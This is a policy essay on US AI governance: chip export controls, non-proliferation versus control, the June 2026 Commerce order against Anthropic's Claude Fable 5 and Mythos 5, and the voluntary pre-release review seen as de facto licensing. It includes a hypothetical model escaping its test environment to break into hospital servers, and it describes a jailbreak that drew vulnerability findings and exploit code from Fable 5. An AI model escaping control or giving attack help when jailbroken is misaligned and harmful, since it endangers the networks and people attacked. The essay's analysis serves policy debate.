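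Other chips went to China with Washington's approval. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then about 18 months behind its best products, to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such sales and began to judge applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). For each chip, a seller's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips had to pass through the US for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster.

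China's import limits turned out to restrict H200 sales more than US export controls did. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were negligible. Sales of the H200 and related chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, still only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were by then in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, had not let them in.

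The controls are hard to evaluate because officials have never agreed on their purpose. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so nobody had to specify a goal. A policy meant to keep Chinese developers a year behind would need different evidence of success from one meant to deny chips to the Chinese army.

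### One model without control, forty with it

Whatever their goal, export controls on chips affect who can build or run a model, not what the model does. Suppose a company has trained the only model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and keeps the only copy of the weights on a guarded cluster. During a test, the model gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital's servers, although nobody told it to. No chips or copies are missing, so non-proliferation has succeeded completely, but the company has lost control of what its model does. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much like this, since OpenAI had not released the models involved.

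If 40 companies in a dozen countries each had a model just as capable, non-proliferation would have failed. Each company would still control its own model if it kept the model on a closed network, understood how it behaves and could stop it in time. The US government might control very few of these models, because most would be in other countries, but it might have no reason to object.

The second case is less stable than it looks. Suppose each of the 40 companies has a 99% chance of keeping control of its model for a year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or about 67%. That leaves about a one in three chance that at least one model gets out of control in a year, compared with one in 100 if only one company had such a model. Spread makes loss of control more likely because it gives more people the opportunity to make a mistake. It also makes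 misuse more likely, because some of the people who acquire a model may want to do harm.

Preventing the spread of a technology and improving control over it sometimes require opposite policies. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. The Soviets already had the bomb, and Americans were safer if no rogue officer could fire one, though a policy of pure non-proliferation would have withheld the locks. The same reasoning would favour giving Chinese developers any reliable method of containing AI agents, while still denying them chips.

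### The case for keeping AI scarce

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) published a strategy for superintelligence that included a non-proliferation programme. Toner explains the reasoning behind such programmes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. As AI gets better at programming and science, it could at some point make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen. Some people would certainly try, existing defences would not reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Supporters conclude that governments must keep such models away from those people.

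Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three non-proliferation measures for AI. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them out of the wrong hands, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft, and technical safeguards would make models refuse to help with attacks. The third measure controls the model's behaviour, so even a non-proliferation programme needs some control in the ordinary sense.

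The non-proliferation controls proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" target terrorists and other malicious actors. The paper deals with rivalry between great powers separately, through a form of deterrence in which each state would sabotage another's bid for AI dominance. American export controls are aimed mainly at China, so evidence that they slow Chinese developers is little help in judging whether they would stop a terrorist group.

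### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three important respects. First, AI is much more general. Nuclear fission has a few major uses, of which weapons matter most, while a language model can help almost any business, so restricting AI would block far more beneficial uses. Klyman and Piliero make a similar point about inspection. A model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent, and inspectors have no equivalent of bomb-grade enrichment to look for.

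The essay's second objection is that suppliers cannot reliably withhold any of the inputs to AI. The essay describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers already move chips in bulk, China may in time learn to make comparable ones, and developers can use fewer chips as their methods improve.

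The third objection is that keeping a country behind in AI achieves less than keeping it from getting nuclear weapons. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, so preventing its first bomb achieves a great deal. AI is more like engines or electricity, where a better version gives a larger advantage and an older one is still useful. Keeping a country two years behind therefore leaves it with most of the benefits and many of the dangers. The essay concedes that superintelligence might change this if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

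Published weights make all three objections stronger. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of strong models. If these models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then according to the essay, governments no longer have a small set of companies or machines to control. American export rules might have delayed the training of these models, but they cannot retrieve copies that are already published. And if the US government restricts American models, some customers will move to Chinese ones that it cannot switch off.

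Toner's own objection is that any fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time, even though the frontier gets more expensive each year. A government can track who is building the most powerful model by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a particular hacking ability from criminals, it must watch more and more people as the cost falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until officials had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

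She recommends treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer". After a frontier model becomes able to do something dangerous, other models will take months or years to catch up, and society can use that time to prepare. Power companies could fix their software, for example, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also argued that limiting the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses.

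Toner accepts some restrictions. She favours modest delays that lengthen the buffer, and she admits that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together. Her argument covers only misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Whether chips are scarce enough

Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone who wants eight chips in a basement, but she concedes that they are much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands. That does not require chips to be as scarce as plutonium, only scarce enough that a rival cannot easily obtain a very large number.

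The trouble that smugglers and middlemen go to is good evidence that Chinese companies cannot buy equivalent chips at home. American chipmakers often argue that China will sell chips to a third country if the US does not. When the United Arab Emirates sought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this claim was "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China could make. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects the November rule to have no effect on its total revenue, because it has more orders than it can fill.

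Beijing's refusal of H200s is harder to interpret. It could mean that Chinese chips are now good enough, or that the Chinese government will accept slower progress to avoid depending on Nvidia. In the second case, chips are still scarce, but American controls are helping to create the Chinese industry that would end the scarcity. AI Frontiers argues that export controls in general gain a limited period of time, and that the government imposing them then has to decide how to use it.

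That period may be short. The November rule's threshold is about 750 chips, while a large frontier training run may use 100,000. The estimates of progress in training methods that Barnett cites imply that 750 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after about four and a half years if progress is slow, or 14 months if it is fast. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same capability, much as it had to keep raising the one for powerful computers in the 1990s.

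### How a government could lose the ability to stop

Barnett connects control with non-proliferation by asking whether governments that became convinced AI development was too dangerous could still halt it. He imagines a regime in which the major powers ban training above a certain amount of computing, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. He identifies 15 developments that would make such a regime impossible, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult to reverse.

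The spread of hardware is one difficulty in controlling AI chips. Most are in a few large data centres, so officials could find most of them today. But a ban can fail even if governments find 95% of the chips, because the other 5% may be enough to train a dangerous model. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave few records. Methods for splitting a training run among many small sites would make detection harder, since each site could stay below the size that inspectors monitor.

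Barnett counts better algorithms among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a technique. If progress continued until one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, no government could enforce a ban by monitoring chips. A lasting halt would therefore also require limits on some AI research. Such limits are conceivable now because few people can advance the frontier, but that would not help once AI systems could do the research themselves.

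Releasing a dangerous model's weights is the hardest step to undo. Before release, a government can concentrate on training, which takes a huge cluster, but afterwards it has to stop people from running the model, which takes only a few chips. Even an unreleased model is a problem, because developers routinely make many copies of the weights during training, and one could be leaked or stolen before anyone starts monitoring them. The company in the first example above would therefore have created a danger for every government by training its model, even if the model never spread.

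Barnett argues that governments should act early because they cannot tell in advance how many loose chips or how much progress would be too much. This argument is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as counting chips, but less convincing for heavier ones, since the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction. His full regime would also need China's agreement and inspections of military sites. As a precedent, Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those treaties left both sides with large arsenals. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that great powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace with another.

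Some of Barnett's recommendations would not need a treaty. The US could require new chips to report their location securely in order to work, and place inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear power stations. Barnett would also have governments discourage chip sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in large data centres that officials can find. By contrast, the November rule may make Chinese AI training harder for American officials to monitor. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers who can no longer rent large numbers of chips abroad may do more of their training at home.

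## The export order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips. That month the Commerce Department imposed controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order restricted only foreigners' access, but within hours nobody, including Americans, could use either model.

### Three days on the market

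Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not get dangerous help.

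The government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. A person close to the company said officials had also approved the model's release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11.

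Accounts of the next day conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. White House officials said they spent hours asking the company to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

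The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

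Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many people use a model indirectly, through another company's sales software or coding tools, and that an American customer may have foreign staff. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

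### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 14, cybersecurity professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and more than 120 people eventually signed it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the legal basis and evidence for the order. On June 23, Legion, a legal technology startup and Anthropic customer, sued the government.

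Lutnick partly relented on June 26, though Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex to his letter, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use the model too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

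On June 30 Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change", but the letter did not define either condition.

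Anthropic said in its announcement that it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused ordinary coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers to help the testers. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government testing and research.

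Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. In those tests, every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

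### The law that the letter cites

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. BIS, the bureau behind the chip controls, administers it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods.

BIS usually restricts a product by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

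The regulations also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa does. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

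According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June 12 letter cited two provisions. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The regulation defines the forbidden use narrowly, as work on listed military items that supports such a service. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

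Reuters reported that the letter did mention a risk of diversion to military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be true, because the law requires the letter to name the risk and Lutnick offered no evidence for it. The order was also much broader than the provision behind it, since an office worker in Canada needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence officer did. Commerce could answer that someone in Beijing can use an account opened in Canada, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

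The second provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce set controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", but only those the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and a public comment period. Within that limit, Commerce can impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", which sounds like exactly what Lutnick did.

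The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications need. That accounts for how BIS sends a letter, but not for how the government had identified the two models as an emerging technology, which House members had asked about in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). If nobody carried out the identification process, the second provision gives the order little support.

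### Whether using a model counts as an export

A more basic legal problem is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Its customers send requests to a model running in a data centre and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things Commerce might have been trying to control. The first is the weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The second is dangerous outputs, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The third is all access to the running model, which the letter controlled and which is the hardest to justify.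 Rozenshtein still thinks there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code.

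Commerce's best counterargument is that access to a model can pass on some of its abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. But object code can also pass on some of a model's abilities, and the regulations exempt object code.

BIS's earlier advice that remote access is not an export also counts against Commerce. Mayer Brown points to three opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The House passed a remote-access bill in January 2026, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

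Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using it to control anything a separate statute protects as "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion's lawyers argued that the models qualified, but no court has decided whether they do.

### Safety or leverage

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic had given a different account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

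Officials may also have had reasons they did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

Some people suspected the order was punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. Officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models in the same way, even though some of those models could find the same flaws. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution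 about national security.

Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that other models posed less risk because none was as capable as Mythos. That is a reasonable explanation for singling out Anthropic, because a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have exposed abilities that weaker models lack. But the government has not published any evidence that Amazon's jailbreak came close to a complete failure. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests that it was not concerned only about Anthropic.

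Officials used the order as leverage, whatever their motive for imposing it. Commerce's terms for lifting the controls included promises about future models, which fixing one jailbreak did not require. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In September, Lutnick said he now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

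### What the order controlled

Commerce was mainly worried about misuse, and an export control was a poor fit for that worry because it is designed to keep technology from foreign countries. If Anthropic had been able to reliably tell American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while British hospitals, which one member of Parliament said had been using Fable 5, lost the model. The order prevented misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, so Americans lost access too.

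The order could not do much to keep this particular ability out of China either. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials feared that a wider jailbreak would soon follow, a short pause was a cautious response, and it was easy to reverse, unlike publishing a model's weights.

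Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. The partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks. If the goal was to make American networks safer, this worked against it.

Commerce had effective control over whether the models were available. It sent one letter and they were offline that evening, whereas its chip controls have been evaded for years. The letter worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and obeyed. Commerce had much less control over who lost access. It became more precise on June 26, when it approved about 100 institutions by name, but according to Anthropic, the product had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

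The government's knowledge of the models is harder to judge. Its testers had examined Fable 5 before the release, yet the finding that alarmed officials came from Amazon. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of Commerce, the testing centre then called CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", including the original ones in place when Lutnick sent his letter. CAISI may have known things it could not publish, but Congress and the public have not seen an assessment that supports the order.

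### Who could overrule it

Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented Legion, criticises the June 30 letter for promising no notice, hearing or appeal before Commerce reimposes the controls. The general regulations do offer a limited appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by a bureau action has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary. In this case that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. The under secretary can refuse a hearing, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. His decision is final within the department.

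Export controls are also difficult to challenge in court. The U.S. Code exempts them from the usual requirement to consult the public on new rules and from the ordinary procedure by which courts review agency actions. This largely limits challengers to arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. The government can also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the challenger.

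Anthropic had the strongest grounds to sue but negotiated instead. It was preparing to go public and had the most to lose from a long dispute. Foreign governments had no formal say, and several European politicians responded by calling for AI that the US government could not switch off.

Legion sued, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law. But it dropped the case after the models came back online, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. Commerce could keep using a power that no court has confirmed, as long as it lifts future controls before a judge rules.

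## Federal review of models before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, and it disclaimed any authority for a compulsory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had withdrawn a model from the public because of a government order, and OpenAI had held one back at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States had begun to license AI models without passing a law.

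### What the order set up

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted the order. When the company announced in April how well the model could hack, the White House had no legal authority to block a model and no threshold for when to do so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request about Mythos, at the risk of worsening its relations with the administration.

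For weeks people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that must approve new medicines, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The administration chose something milder. The American Courant reports that Trump pulled back a similar draft on May 21. Officials had planned to have 90 days with each model but cut this to 30 to win over sceptical companies, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

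The order gives the central role to the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The NSA was to work with other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Its director then decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not count unless it was also good at hacking.

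Developers can ask for a ruling on whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Just Security points out that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a company and the government could in principle agree never to release it to anyone else.

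The review process is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that waited longer than 30 days could not sue the government for breaking the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that, because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. It also thought foreign companies might hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The NYU Stern Center, by contrast, saw the benchmark as the foundation of a workable mandatory system, since any such system would need a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

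### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models offline. Instead, it released the model that day to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

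The twelve-day delay was short, but no finished rules governed it. The agencies had until August 1 to write the voluntary framework that the executive order called for. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says nobody had defined when the 30-day period began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when the period ended.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios.

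Even the leading companies had not seen the details of the framework's final version before a White House briefing on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to join without being able to read it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

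The Trump administration's AI framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration could hardly expect Chinese developers to volunteer their models for testing by the NSA. But review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. The framework therefore concentrates on closed American models, which the government can already get taken offline.

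In September the government also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, not to share their latest models with the UK's AI Security Institute, which usually tests leading models before release, until American officials had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report of the request. Neither company confirmed it to ITPro, but a senior US official defended it to Politico as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

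The executive order does not mention foreign testers. If the report is right, officials were using a voluntary cybersecurity scheme to decide which allied governments could examine a model, and when. The policy does not always exclude the British institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a second group of testers might find a problem that the first one missed, and it is less likely to do so if it gets the model late.

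### Whether the review is really voluntary

A licensing law makes it illegal to release a model without permission. No such law applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could legally have released it to everyone on June 26. People who use the term "de facto licensing" mean that a company would be unwise to release a model without permission, even though it would be legal.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, every other developer knows what it might risk by refusing.

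Conner is particularly worried about secrecy. The administration could, for example, approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee, without anyone else finding out. It could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened.

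Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, reached a similar conclusion from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the system involuntary licensing and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that approvals had become an "almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported.

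Ball also describes the cost of delay, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A developer earns its best margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, and each week of waiting shortens that period. Investors in huge data centres also expect the models to have customers worldwide, which they won't if the government lets only about 100 companies use them. Ball has since left the foundation to join OpenAI, which gains from quick releases, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

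A Just Security essay published soon after the order offers a different explanation for why companies cooperate. It argues that large developers may welcome an informal system because they have access to the White House and smaller competitors do not. They could help write the rules, help choose the trusted partners and present themselves as responsible. Altman's reaction to the GPT-5.6 delay suggests that OpenAI did not like the arrangement. But both explanations could be right, since a company may dislike waiting and still benefit if its smaller rivals have to wait longer.

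The administration answers that participation is voluntary and that its order rules out licensing. Officials can also point out that they cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks and that OpenAI called cooperation the best way to a wider release. The NSA also has some reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry the agency most.

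"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the most capable closed American models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, which had just seen Anthropic lose two models, delayed releasing a model because officials asked it to, then released it widely once they agreed. The evidence still comes from very few releases, and the claim would be considerably weaker if a developer refused a request and suffered no consequences. The description does not fit open models, which anyone can still publish without asking.

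### Why a government might need to stop a model

Several critics of the present system still want the government to be able to block a model. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes, though the company objected to how officials used this power in June. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

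The argument for such a power is that a developer may be the wrong party to decide whether to pause. It loses money and customers by pausing, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. It may also lack information that the government has, such as evidence that a hostile state is already exploiting a flaw. Lawsuits and fines come after the damage, which is too late if the damage is a long power cut or an epidemic. A pause of a few weeks is expensive, as Ball says, but the developer can recover from it.

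The case for a government power to stop a model is stronger than the case for licensing. Under licensing, even harmless models have to wait for permission. With a stop power, developers can release models unless officials object, so most models would face no delay. But officials have to notice the danger in time, which is more likely if they can test models early, and how well they test them depends on their staff and money. For models with open weights, a check after release is of little use.

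### What lawful licensing would need

Compulsory review would first require a statute. The executive order cites no particular law, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that lacked a statutory basis. The Supreme Court's tariff decision makes this more likely. The administration avoids the problem by making requests, because a company cannot easily challenge a request it chose to accept.

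A licensing law would also need public criteria. Federal agencies normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, but the framework went through none of these steps. The government could keep the questions on its hacking test secret while publishing what the test is for, who grades it and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Tech Policy Press would add a time limit on the review, after which the developer could release the model by default. Without a limit, officials could block a model by never finishing its review.

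Developers would need access to a judge who can see the evidence and overrule the agency. The judge would need to rule quickly, because a company that wins after a year has already lost the months when its model was worth most.

The last requirement addresses the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal options for constraining dangerous AI, lists machine speech and "expressive software" among the questions the government must confront before it acts. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring people to get official permission before they speak or publish.

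In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to justify a ban, and bear the burden of proof. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court rejected a permit system for newspaper boxes because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason. A framework for reviewing models that is unpublished and sets no fixed deadline would be hard to defend under either ruling.

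But it is uncertain whether these rulings apply to AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 and called the rules a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order banning a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

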